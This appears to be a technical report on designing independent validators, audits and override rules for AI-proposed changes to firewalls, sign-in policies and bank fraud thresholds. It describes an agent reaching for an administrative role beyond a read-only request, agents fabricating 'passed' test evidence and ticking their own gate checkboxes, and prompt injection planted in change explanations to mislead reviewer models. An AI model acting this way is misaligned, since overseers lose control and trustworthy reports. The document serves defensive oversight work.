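A language model can catch errors that a formal tool can't detect without a precise specification. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the AI agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A separate automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

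Reviewers of different kinds can still share a source of error. If the manager in the contractor example had mistakenly requested the exemption for the whole External group, a formal tool and a language model would both have accepted the change because it matched the request. A person who knows how many contractors the company employs could catch the mistake, but only if the review shows the number of accounts. Before adding a reviewer, an organisation should list what each one relies on, such as the specification, the membership list or the logs, because an error in a source they all use can get past all of them.

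### How CrowdStrike's validator passed a faulty update

On 19 July 2024, a CrowdStrike update written by people, not an AI system, crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why an automatic validator had passed the update.

CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and regularly receives small files with new rules for recognising attacks. In February 2024, the company added a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test rule and all the early real ones accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it.

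One of two new rules released on 19 July required a particular value for the 21st input. The validator passed the rule because the definition it checked against listed 21 inputs. The software on a customer's computer had no 21st value, so when it tried to read one, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. The company had released the rule based on its tests in March, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier rules. None of these three seemingly separate reasons for confidence involved a rule that used the 21st input.

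Running each new rule in the actual software would have been a simple test, and a more independent check than having a second program read the same definition. CrowdStrike has since added such a test for every new rule. It also checks the number of inputs when it builds the software, tests every field with specific values, and releases rules in stages.

### Reading the live state

CrowdStrike's validator relied on an incorrect description of the software. A validator for AI-driven changes takes the same risk if it accepts the AI system's account of the current settings. Suppose an AI system proposes opening a database to 10.1.0.0/16 and supplies both the old and the new firewall rules. If its copy of the old rules mistakenly shows that range as already allowed, the validator finds no newly permitted addresses and accepts the change.

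The validator should therefore read the live rules, group memberships and thresholds itself, with its own read-only credentials, and work out the difference. The AI system's account is still useful as a claim to test. If its account lists one office with access to the database but the live rules admit three, the system may have planned the change on false information, and the validator should hold the change.

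### Text that misleads a reviewer

An AI system usually sends an explanation with its change. A formal tool ignores the explanation, but a language model may give it weight, as the preference for documented code suggests. A note such as "the security team has already approved this address range" could lead a model to accept a block that it would otherwise question. The AI system might write this because it misread a ticket or because an attacker planted the sentence there.

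*The End of Code Review* calls for organisations to treat such attacks on the reviewer as a major threat, and notes that no defence fully solves the problem. Anthropic commissioned a test in which hidden instructions tried to make AI agents leak data, commit fraud or steal credentials. With an automated reviewer checking the agents' actions, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic sells the Claude models, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time the results appeared. The test covered coding and browsing agents, so it does not give a success rate for attacks involving firewall or sign-in changes.

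Hiding the explanation is less certain to help a model find honest mistakes. In Song's study, a reviewer in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, and one that had seen the whole conversation in which the model wrote the work scored 27.1%. The difference was not significant. Withholding the original request raised the scores of the two weaker outside models by 2.2 and 3.0 percentage points but barely changed the strongest model's score.

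A sensible arrangement is to have the model review the change twice. It first sees only the difference the validator calculated, the requester's specification, and the invariants. It then reads the AI system's explanation, which may prompt new objections but can't reverse any from the first round. An attacker can still hide instructions in a rule's name or a comment field, so the validator should replace such text with neutral labels where it can.

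### People as reviewers

Companies often make a person the final safeguard. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before many actions, and Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, replacing the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two.

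The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an administrator protecting a real network. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused six of those it allowed, leaving 110 that both missed. Their misses were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.09, but adding the testers lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4% because the testers missed so many commands themselves. A second reviewer therefore has to be reasonably accurate as well as prone to different mistakes.

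People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected many plans over taste rather than safety, but the gap suggests that an organisation should save its reviewers for a few important changes and show them the consequences. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

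Formal approval by someone outside the team has a poor record too. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group at Google, surveys people who build and run software. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found no evidence that approval by an outside body, such as a change board or a senior manager, was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Organisations that required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers in software delivery.

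Defenders of independent checks can reply that the respondents were mostly describing slow committees. A board that meets once a week and reads summaries is unlikely to notice a wrong address range, while a program can compare the rules in seconds, and the survey did not test that kind of check. The survey also relied on the respondents' own reports and could not show cause and effect, since an organisation with many failures may introduce a board in response. The finding is a good reason not to send every AI-driven change to a committee, but it is little evidence for or against automated validation.

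### Testing a reviewer with seeded faults

An organisation can test its reviewers by submitting changes with known faults. It can create these by altering good past changes, for example by widening an address block, deleting a condition from a permission policy or raising a fraud threshold above its permitted range. It should add changes that caused earlier incidents. The set also needs harmless changes, including some that look unusual, to measure how often the reviewers block changes they should allow.

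The test changes should arrive through the normal queue without any label. A separate program, which neither the AI system nor the reviewer controls, should keep a list of the faulty changes and block each one after the reviewer's decision, before it reaches the live system. The program must block a faulty change even if the reviewer accepts it, so the operator should first try the program with harmless changes.

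The results should always include the miss rate, the false-block rate and the delay together. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 20 are bad, and compares two validators:

| | Validator A | Validator B |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 5% |
| False-block rate | 1% | 20% |
| Typical delay | 4 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Bad changes accepted each month | 2 | 1 |
| Good changes stopped each month | About 10 | 196 |

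B has a lower miss rate and is faster, but only 19 of the 215 changes it stops each month are bad. Staff who have to release the other 196 will probably start to override it without looking. A might still be too slow to approve an urgent block on an attacker. The operator should also report the slowest decisions, because a validator that usually takes five seconds may occasionally take an hour.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often rejected correct code and also accepted faulty code. According to the paper, asking a model to explain its decision and propose a fix can shift the balance between these errors instead of reducing both. The operator should therefore repeat the test after any change to the reviewer's prompt or model.

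The same faults can be used to measure the correlation between two reviewers' misses. If each reviewer misses 30 of 300 faults and 15 of those misses are shared, the joint miss rate is 5%. The formula then gives *ρ* = (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.44. The 15 shared misses are worth reading one by one, because they show what a third reviewer would have to catch.

### What 300 tests can prove

Suppose a validator catches all of 300 seeded faults. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%:

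(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The true miss rate is therefore probably below 1%. When no test produces a miss, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so with 30 tests it is about 10%. A single miss in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

Testing can't practically show that a miss rate is very low, because showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million test faults without a miss. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They added that combining several versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently when failure rates are this low.

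The weak point of the 1% figure is its assumption that the seeded faults resemble the bad changes the validator will actually face. If a tenth of real bad changes are of a kind that the test left out, and the validator misses all of them, its true miss rate is at least 10%, even if it scored perfectly on the test. CrowdStrike tested its new type of rule with a fixed set of 12 automated test cases, all of which accepted any value for the 21st input, so more tests of that kind would also have passed.

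A test can include many faults and still cover few kinds of mistake. If a program makes 300 faults by widening 300 different address blocks, they are close to a single test repeated 300 times. Past incidents are more realistic, but they include only the faults that somebody noticed. If the AI system generates the faults, it may leave out the mistakes it would fail to detect.

The faults should therefore come from several sources, including service owners and outside testers who try to get a bad change accepted. The operator should report the miss rate for each kind of fault separately, and needs 300 tests of each kind to support a 1% limit on its miss rate. Some of the faults should stay secret from the validator's developers. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety problems. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to learn from and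 kept another set secret. Anthropic's improved automated check caught about half of the secret attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the rate for real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the check's weaknesses. But some harmful changes to a real firewall or sign-in rule will also come from attackers looking for weaknesses. An operator should therefore keep results for deliberate attacks and ordinary mistakes separate, since an average would depend on an arbitrary mix of the two.

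## Arranging who appoints, pays and can overrule the reviewer

A reviewer that catches every seeded fault in a test can still fail to stop a bad change if a manager overrules the reviewer, cuts its budget or decides which changes it sees. Better checking methods do not remove these risks, so the organisation has to address them when it sets up the reviewer's role.

### Three kinds of independence

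IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technically independent reviewers took no part in building the system, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where possible. With managerial independence, a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. With financial independence, the developers do not control the reviewers' budget. For a gate, the team that runs the AI system and the company that supplies it take the place of the developers.

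Reviewers can have one kind without the others. The AI system that exempted 1,900 accounts from the phone code instead of 40 would get past all three of these teams:

| Independence | Arrangement | What happens to the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Technical only | The reviewers read the live membership list with their own tool, but the head of the AI programme manages them and sets their budget | They find the 1,860 unintended accounts, and the head of the programme releases the change anyway |
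| Managerial only | The reviewers answer to the chief risk officer and choose what to check, but the AI programme pays for their time and supplies their data | They rely on an old list that shows 40 members, and accept the change |
| Financial only | The board funds the reviewers, but the AI programme provides their tools and selects the changes they see | The programme classes the exemption as routine, and they never see it |

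Financial dependence is the hardest kind to notice, because nobody has to order the reviewers to accept anything. Suppose the AI programme pays for 40 hours of manual review a month and each review takes half an hour, so the reviewers can examine 80 changes. If the programme overspends and cuts review to 10 hours, they can examine only 20, and the other 60 go through with less scrutiny.

### Five arrangements compared

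The following table compares five ways to appoint a reviewer. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Reviewer | Who appoints and pays it | What it can see | Speed | Can it block a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | The chief risk officer or head of security, from the company's budget | Settings, logs and business context | Seconds for its programs, minutes to hours for its staff | Yes, through the gate |
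| Internal audit | The board's audit committee | Anything it requests, usually after the event | Weeks | No |
| Tool from a different supplier | The security team buys it | The systems that the customer connects to it | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if the gate requires its acceptance |
| Outside firm with live read access | The board or chief risk officer, under a contract | Live settings, but little business context | Minutes to hours | Only if the gate waits for its answer |
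| Shared industry or public body | Its members or the state, through fees or taxes | Reports and samples | Days to months | Rarely, though it may withdraw a certificate or order a correction |

An internal review team knows the business best, but its members work for the same employer as the people whose work they reject. They may hope for a promotion into the AI programme, or dread another argument with its head. If both teams report to the same manager, and that manager has a deadline to meet, the manager can settle every dispute in favour of speed.

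Internal audit reports directly to the board but works too slowly to block changes in real time. It also should not approve individual changes, because it would later have to audit its own decisions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank supervisors, likewise expects internal audit to evaluate whether validation is rigorous, and generally not to repeat it.

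The main weakness of a tool from a different supplier is that the customer controls it. The customer's security team chooses the tool's settings, can switch off a rule that causes complaints, and may not renew the contract if the tool blocks too much. The tool may also use the same underlying language model as the AI system, and so make the same errors.

Reviewers from an outside firm have no career inside the company to protect when they refuse a change, but their firm still has to worry about losing the client. They may also miss things an insider would know, such as that the company has only 40 contractors.

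A shared body depends less on any single client, but it tends to be slow and general, and a mistake in its rules affects every member at once. California has passed a law, SB 813, that could produce bodies of roughly this kind. According to MLex (2026), it creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. They would assess whether a system complies with state law, which is a very different task from deciding in real time whether a firewall rule may go live.

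Because these arrangements have different weaknesses, a large organisation can combine several of them. The internal team can make the immediate decisions, while internal audit and an outside firm check whether those decisions are sound.

### When one supplier sells both the AI and its checker

A company may buy the AI system and its validator from the same supplier, often because both come with the supplier's cloud platform. The supplier knows its own product and can connect the two quickly. But every change the validator rejects makes the supplier's AI system look less reliable, so the supplier has a reason to keep the validator lenient. If the supplier updates a model that both products use, the same blind spot can appear in both at once. An attacker who breaks into the supplier may also reach both.

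How serious this conflict is depends on how the checker works. AWS supplies both the cloud platform and CheckNoNewAccess, but that check compares policies by logical analysis, and the customer can test it on policies for which the correct answer is known. If the checker is instead a language model that judges whether a change "looks safe", the supplier can much more easily change how lenient it is without the customer noticing.

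The customer can reduce the risk without replacing either product. It should write and store the invariants itself, keep its seeded faults secret from the supplier, and run a few simple checks that use none of the supplier's software. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists questions that a US supervisor encourages banks to consider, including whether vendors must give advance notice of material changes and whether the bank can test, restrict or end its use of the system. For a joint purchase, the customer also needs a contractual right to drop either the checker or the AI system and keep the other.

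The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits. Under the guidelines, the people who manage the AI systems must also not influence or control the assessment. A certificate that the provider obtained for its own checker would therefore not be enough.

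### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence that payment affects a reviewer's honesty comes from audits of factory pollution. In Gujarat, India, certain factories had to commission environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher.

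Researchers ran a two-year field experiment with the state's environmental regulator. A randomly chosen group of factories kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory's reading met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions varied between factories). Because the factories got all the changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

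Each of the three main changes has a counterpart in a company:

- **Random assignment** applies to human reviewers. Suppose six people may approve a change and two of them are lenient. A requester who can choose will go to those two every time, but a random draw sends them only a third of the requests.
- **Central payment** means that the board or the chief risk officer, not the AI programme, funds the validator.
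- **Repeat checks** mean that somebody else re-examines a random share of accepted changes. If the share is *r* and a reviewer has wrongly accepted *n* changes, the chance of re-examining at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For ten wrong acceptances, that is 40% if *r* is 5%, and 89% if *r* is 20%.

Payment influences a program less directly than a person, because a program does not lose income when it refuses a change. But people choose the program, set its limits and decide whether to keep it, and they may have the same motives as the auditors in Gujarat. Central payment should therefore cover the salaries of the people who make these decisions as well as the cost of the software.

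The experiment also dealt with dishonest reporting, and better incentives do not fix other kinds of error. They would not have helped CrowdStrike's validator in 2024, because its definition of the rules was wrong, and they do not remove errors that two language models share. Reporting in Gujarat was very bad to begin with, so a company whose reviewers already report honestly would gain less. Technicians could also measure a chimney again and soon know whether the auditor had told the truth. Someone can recheck a firewall rule in the same way, but it may take months to show that a fraud threshold is wrong.

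### "Effective challenge" in US bank guidance

Bank supervisors have long used the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and get problems corrected. According to the Federal Reserve, these reviewers need the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about changes. A reviewer who finds an error in a fraud model but cannot get it corrected has not provided effective challenge.

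The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, made the term central to guidance they issued in 2011. Those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models unsafely. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

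The revised text keeps effective challenge. But according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, it puts less weight on validators' independence than the 2011 text, which detailed reporting lines, pay and authority. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than" on organisational structure, though the guidance does mention conflicts of interest between the groups that develop models and those that validate them. The Gujarat result suggests that banks should take those conflicts seriously, since how auditors were appointed and paid seems to have determined how rigorous the audits were.

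The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It also excludes fixed rules that involve no statistical, economic or financial theory. A single fraud system can therefore be partly inside the guidance and partly outside it:

| Part of the system | Does the 2026 guidance cover it? |
|---|---|
| A statistical model that estimates each payment's chance of fraud | Yes |
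| An agent, built on a language model, that proposes a new threshold | No |
| A program that refuses any threshold above 0.06 | No |

The agencies let the bank decide which controls suit the excluded parts under its own risk management. They also planned to ask the industry for information about banks' use of AI.

The OCC filled some of this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that focuses on generative and agentic systems. The title uses the US government's new name for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, but it shows what examiners may ask about. According to the National Law Review, a human reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, modify or halt the system's actions, and just clicking an approval button may not count as oversight.

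The OCC's framework ranks uses of AI in four illustrative tiers, based mainly on their consequences and autonomy. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists systems that release fraud holds among those that may get closer attention. An agent that raises a fraud threshold has much the same effect as one that releases holds, but on many payments at once. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system only once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with updates or prompts.

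Supervisors were asking such questions before the framework appeared. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times and based on unnamed sources, describes US regulators asking banks how they limit, approve and track AI agents' actions and how they can shut the agents down.

### Assurance levels and California's auditor registry

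*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that outsiders can judge how much confidence an audit deserves. The proposal covers companies that develop the most capable AI models, not the banks and other firms that use them. At higher levels, auditors rely less on information from the company and examine the whole organisation rather than mainly a particular system.

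| Level | Place in the proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice, and a starting point for all developers of the most capable models |
| 2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements |
| 3 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Not yet feasible; auditors could rule out significant deception by the company |

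An organisation that hires an outside firm to check its validator could apply the idea behind the levels. A firm that has read only the organisation's own reports offers weaker assurance than one that has read the live rules and submitted secret seeded faults, and it should say so in its report. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, much as a validator needs a new test after its model changes.

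Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. These are still only proposals, and Brundage and colleagues concede that payment by the audited company is a problem and that alternatives are still needed.

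California's AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, makes some of these safeguards law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

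A registered auditor must not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although ordinary payment for the audit does not count. It must not evaluate its own work. Its staff may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit, and it may not assign anyone who, as an employee of that company in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the subject matter. Its report must describe what it could not assess and any material gaps in its access. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements through their own professional standards.

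The law does not require any company to have an audit, and it lets the audited company choose and pay the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The law would probably not cover an ordinary internal validator that checks firewall changes, but its ban on evaluating one's own work is still a useful test for the joint supplier. A supplier that built a customer's AI system could not conduct a covered audit of it, even as a registered auditor, so the customer should hesitate to accept the supplier's checker as its only reviewer.

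### When outsiders lack context, cause delay or attract attackers

Security staff have reasonable grounds to resist an outside reviewer, who may refuse a good change for lack of context. For example, if a company opens an office for 200 employees, the office's network addresses will look unfamiliar to an outside firm, and a refusal to allow them would keep those employees from working.

The outside firm can avoid most such mistakes if it controls the rules and a program inside the company checks changes against them. For example, the firm writes the rule "only address blocks on the office register may reach the database" and signs each version with a cryptographic key. The program runs only signed rules. The staff who manage the company's buildings keep the register up to date, not the AI system or its operators. The buildings staff can add the new office without asking the outside firm,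 but they cannot change the rule.

This design also addresses much of the complaint about delay. The local check takes seconds and keeps working with the last signed rules if the connection to the outside firm fails. The firm's staff get involved only if the local program rejects a change or someone proposes a new rule.

The firm can review urgent protective changes after they take effect. If an attack begins at 02:00, the emergency program blocks the attacker's address for an hour, and the firm examines the block in the morning. Similarly, the Federal Reserve's guidance says a bank may use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, but should then consider controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Later review does not suit a change that opens access to a database.

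The danger to the reviewer is harder to remove. Its records can include a map of every permitted connection, a list of accounts exempt from the phone code and the score below which the bank stops no payments. A thief who stole the records of a reviewer with 50 clients would have this information about all 50. Supervisors face a similar problem. In July 2026, the three US bank agencies issued a joint statement on handling highly sensitive information, which the OCC's *Examinations* (2026) announced.

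If a thief steals the outside firm's credentials, read-only access prevents them from changing settings but not from reading them. The company should keep the raw settings on its own network and let the local program send out only the verdict, the name of the rule and a count, such as "256 new addresses". The company can also log everything the firm reads and issue credentials that last for one session.

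The less the firm sees, the more it has to trust a program that runs on its client's machines, so it should sometimes inspect the raw settings directly. Brundage and colleagues suggest a method from other industries, in which a few members of the audit team view the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

If the outside firm owns the rules, an attacker who takes over its signing key could weaken the gate. Any rule that loosens a control should therefore need two signatures, one from the outside firm and one from the company.

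### Who may override a refusal

Every validator sometimes refuses a good change, so somebody must be able to override it. Neither the AI system nor the person who requested the change should have that power, and the team that runs the AI system should not have it either. The right person depends on the harm that a wrong override could cause:

| Refused change | Who may override | How long it lasts | Later review |
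|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow block during an attack | The security officer on call | One hour | Next working day |
| New access for listed accounts or addresses | The owner of the affected service and a security officer outside the AI team, together | 24 hours | Within one working day |
| A change that breaks an invariant | Nobody, until the owners of the invariant have amended it through the gate | Not applicable | Before the change |
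| Access for the AI system to the gate or its rules | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The service owner understands the business need and answers for the damage if the override is wrong. The security officer's role is to question the override. Both should see the validator's specific objection, such as "1,860 accounts beyond the request can now sign in without a phone". Like any other approval, an override should work once, for one exact change.

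The record should contain the refused change, the rule that blocked it, the reason for the override, the information available at the time, the names of both people, the expiry and the steps to restore the old setting. If the two people need more than 24 hours, they have to approve a new override, and the reviewer should examine the first one beforehand.

Someone who took no part in the decision should do the later review and record whether the validator or the override was wrong. If the validator was wrong, its owners should correct the rule instead of relying on repeated overrides. If the override was wrong, the operator should restore the old setting and check who used the access in the meantime.

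Overrides can do more damage than their success rate suggests. If the validator misses a share *m* of bad changes and people override a share *v* of its correct refusals, the share of bad changes that go live is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *v*.

Validator A in the earlier comparison accepted 2 of 20 bad changes a month (a 10% miss rate) and refused the other 18, along with about 10 good ones. Suppose staff override all 10 of the wrong refusals and 2 of the correct ones. Four bad changes then go live instead of 2, which raises the effective miss rate to 0.10 + 0.90 × (2/18) = 20%, even though 10 of the 12 overrides were right. The person who funds the validator should see the effective miss rate every month as well as the number of overrides.

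It should be easier to stop a change the validator has accepted than to override a refusal. Anyone on call could hold an accepted change before release by giving a brief reason. The exception is a protective change during an attack.

### Duties at a large bank

Suppose a bank with 1,000,000 payments a day uses an AI system to propose changes to all three kinds of setting. It could divide the work like this:

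| Duty | Who does it | Who appoints and pays them |
|---|---|---|
| Run the AI system and request changes | The fraud, identity and network teams | Their own departments |
| Set the cost of fraud and of blocked payments | Finance staff | The chief financial officer |
| Run the validator and maintain its rules | A separate validation team | The chief risk officer, with a budget fixed by the board's risk committee |
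| Supply a second checking tool | A company with no part in the AI system | The validation team |
| Submit seeded faults and review overrides | Internal audit | The board's audit committee |
| Re-examine a random 5% of accepted changes | An outside firm with read-only access | The board's audit committee, for a fixed fee |

The bank's duty risk officer acts as the security officer for overrides. If the bank uses the European exemption from strong customer authentication, it also needs the separate audit that the payment standard requires.

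Suppose that on a Friday evening the AI system submits a change to raise the fraud threshold from 0.04 to 0.08, because honest customers are complaining about refused payments. The gate blocks it, since the permitted range ends at 0.06. The head of the fraud team wants an override but cannot grant one, because her team runs the AI system. She calls the duty risk officer and the head of payments, who owns the affected service.

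They can use the earlier figures to estimate the cost of waiting until Monday evening. If only 3% of the affected payments are fraudulent, waiting costs the bank £3,750 a day, or £11,250 over three days. If 9% are fraudulent, releasing the change would cost it £18,750 a day, or £56,250 over three days. They have no measured fraud rate to show which case is closer, so they uphold the refusal. The AI system may still request 0.045, which is within the permitted range and the maximum step. On Monday, the validation team looks up the outcomes of similar payments that the bank released at random.

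The outside firm's 5% sample is meant to show whether the validation team has become careless or too accommodating over several months. The bank should not count on it to catch a particular error, because it would rarely include any one change. The firm should draw the sample itself from the gate's complete list of changes.

### Duties in a three-person security team

A small firm cannot copy this structure. A week has 168 hours, so three people sharing on-call duty each cover 56 hours on top of their ordinary work. If every change needed two of them at any hour, each would cover 112 hours.

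The firm can instead give each person a different duty. An engineer runs the AI system, an analyst runs the validator and holds its credentials, and the team's manager and the owner of the affected service handle overrides together. When one of them is on holiday, another covers the duty, but nobody approves a change they requested. The firm's payment provider sets its fraud threshold, so the validator only has to cover sign-ins and firewalls.

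All three still work for the same manager, so the team has little managerial independence. The firm's finance director therefore hires a small outside company and pays it from a budget that the security team does not control. The company owns about ten rules that the validator runs locally, such as "every administrator must give two proofs of identity". Every quarter, the company submits 30 seeded faults. If the validator catches them all, that puts an upper bound of about 10% on its miss rate. Four such quarters, with 120 different faults, would lower the bound to about 2.5%, provided nobody had changed the validator in between.

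At night, the AI system may apply only a short list of protective actions that expire automatically. Changes that loosen a setting wait until morning. If one cannot wait and the validator has refused it, the person on call must reach the owner of the affected service by phone and tell them how many accounts or addresses the change would admit.

The firm will probably buy the AI system and much of the validator from its cloud provider. For a few pounds a month, it can add a test that uses neither product. A script on a rented computer outside the firm's network tries to connect to the customer database, then tries to sign in to a test account with a password but no phone code. Both attempts should fail. If either succeeds, the script can alert the person on call and send the gate a request to restore the last accepted rules. If the script runs every five minutes, it will detect such an opening,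 on average, two and a half minutes after it appears.

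## Keeping evidence that auditors can check

Outside firms that re-examine a bank's changes and internal auditors who review its overrides have to work from records that other people and programs made. Those records are useful only if they are complete and match what happened on the live system, and if nobody could have altered them afterwards.

### The record of one change

The gate should create one record for every change, including those it refuses. For the earlier request to let a new office reach the customer database, the record could look like this:

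| What the record holds | Example |
|---|---|
| Old and new state | The full firewall rule list before and after, with a hash of each |
| Request | Let 10.1.4.0/24 reach the database on one port, with the name of the person who asked |
| Proposer | The AI system, with the exact versions of its model and instructions |
| Authority | The account it used, the permission that covered the request, and when that permission expires |
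| Checks | Rule comparison, version 3.2: no unintended addresses (14:06). Invariants, version 18: all hold (14:06) |
| Decision | Accepted by the validator at 14:06 |
| Override | None |
| Confirmation from the live system | At 14:08 the firewall's rules matched the approved version. A connection from 10.1.4.20 succeeded and one from 10.1.7.20 failed |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can create a second file with the same hash.

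The version numbers matter most when something turns out to be wrong. If a supplier reports that one version of its model confuses address ranges, the company can list every change that version proposed. Some suppliers update a model without changing its name, so the record should also include the date and any identifier the supplier returns. Recording the version of each check lets an auditor run the same check again.

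The record needs several kinds of evidence because each supports a different claim. *Loop Engineering* makes this point about software releases, where a passing test, an accepted deployment request and a healthy running service are not interchangeable. For the firewall, the rule comparison shows that the new rules are right, but only the reading at 14:08 shows that the firewall is using them. *Loop Engineering* also recommends getting confirmation from a different system than the one that performed the action. A message from the deployment program that it has finished is weaker evidence than the rules on the firewall itself.

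### Evidence newer than the change

Suppose the rule comparison passes at 14:02. At 14:05 the AI system corrects a typing error in its proposal and, in doing so, widens the address block. The 14:02 result is only three minutes old, but it no longer supports the change because the comparison checked the narrower block.

*Loop Engineering* prevents this by tying each piece of evidence to an exact version. A piece of evidence *e* counts towards a required claim only if

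version(*e*) = hash(current change) and result(*e*) = pass.

A time stamp alone is not enough, because a check that ran at 14:06 may have read a stored copy from 14:01. The hash should also cover whatever the change depends on. If a sign-in rule exempts a group, the record should include a hash of the group's membership list, because somebody could add people to the group after the check without altering the rule.

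The requirement applies to the check, not to all the data it uses. A replay of 120-day-old payments is valid evidence for a new fraud threshold if the replay used the final version of the threshold.

Missing evidence has to block the change. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) warns that a project on GitHub, a software development platform, can require a check to pass before anyone merges a change, but a skipped check meets that requirement. The paper's own gate blocks a change if the evidence is missing, its signature is invalid or the hash of a log it cites doesn't match.

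### Who writes the record

The AI system should not write the evidence about its own changes. *Nidus* (2026), which describes a system for AI-assisted engineering, reports that an agent submitted invented evidence during development. It marked features as "passed" without testing them and named a governance audit as the witness. In response, the developers accepted evidence only from registered sources and combined the test and the submission into one operation, so that an agent can't submit a result without running the test.

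The first gates in *IACDM* (2026), a method for developing software with AI, had a similar weakness because they checked boxes that the agent itself ticked. In the later design, a separate process detects the test run and records the result in a field that the agent has no tool to edit. However, an agent with access to the file system could still edit the file containing that field. For a time, the gate also failed because it read the project's state only once, at startup, and missed later results.

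A crash between making a change and recording it can also leave one without the other. *LoopSkill* (2026) prevents this by saving each change of state and its log entry as a single step. That works inside one database but not across a network to a firewall. The gate should therefore write one entry before it sends the new rules and another after it reads them back. If the second entry is missing, the gate has to query the firewall, as it does after a lost reply.

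### Unverified changes in 45 coding sessions

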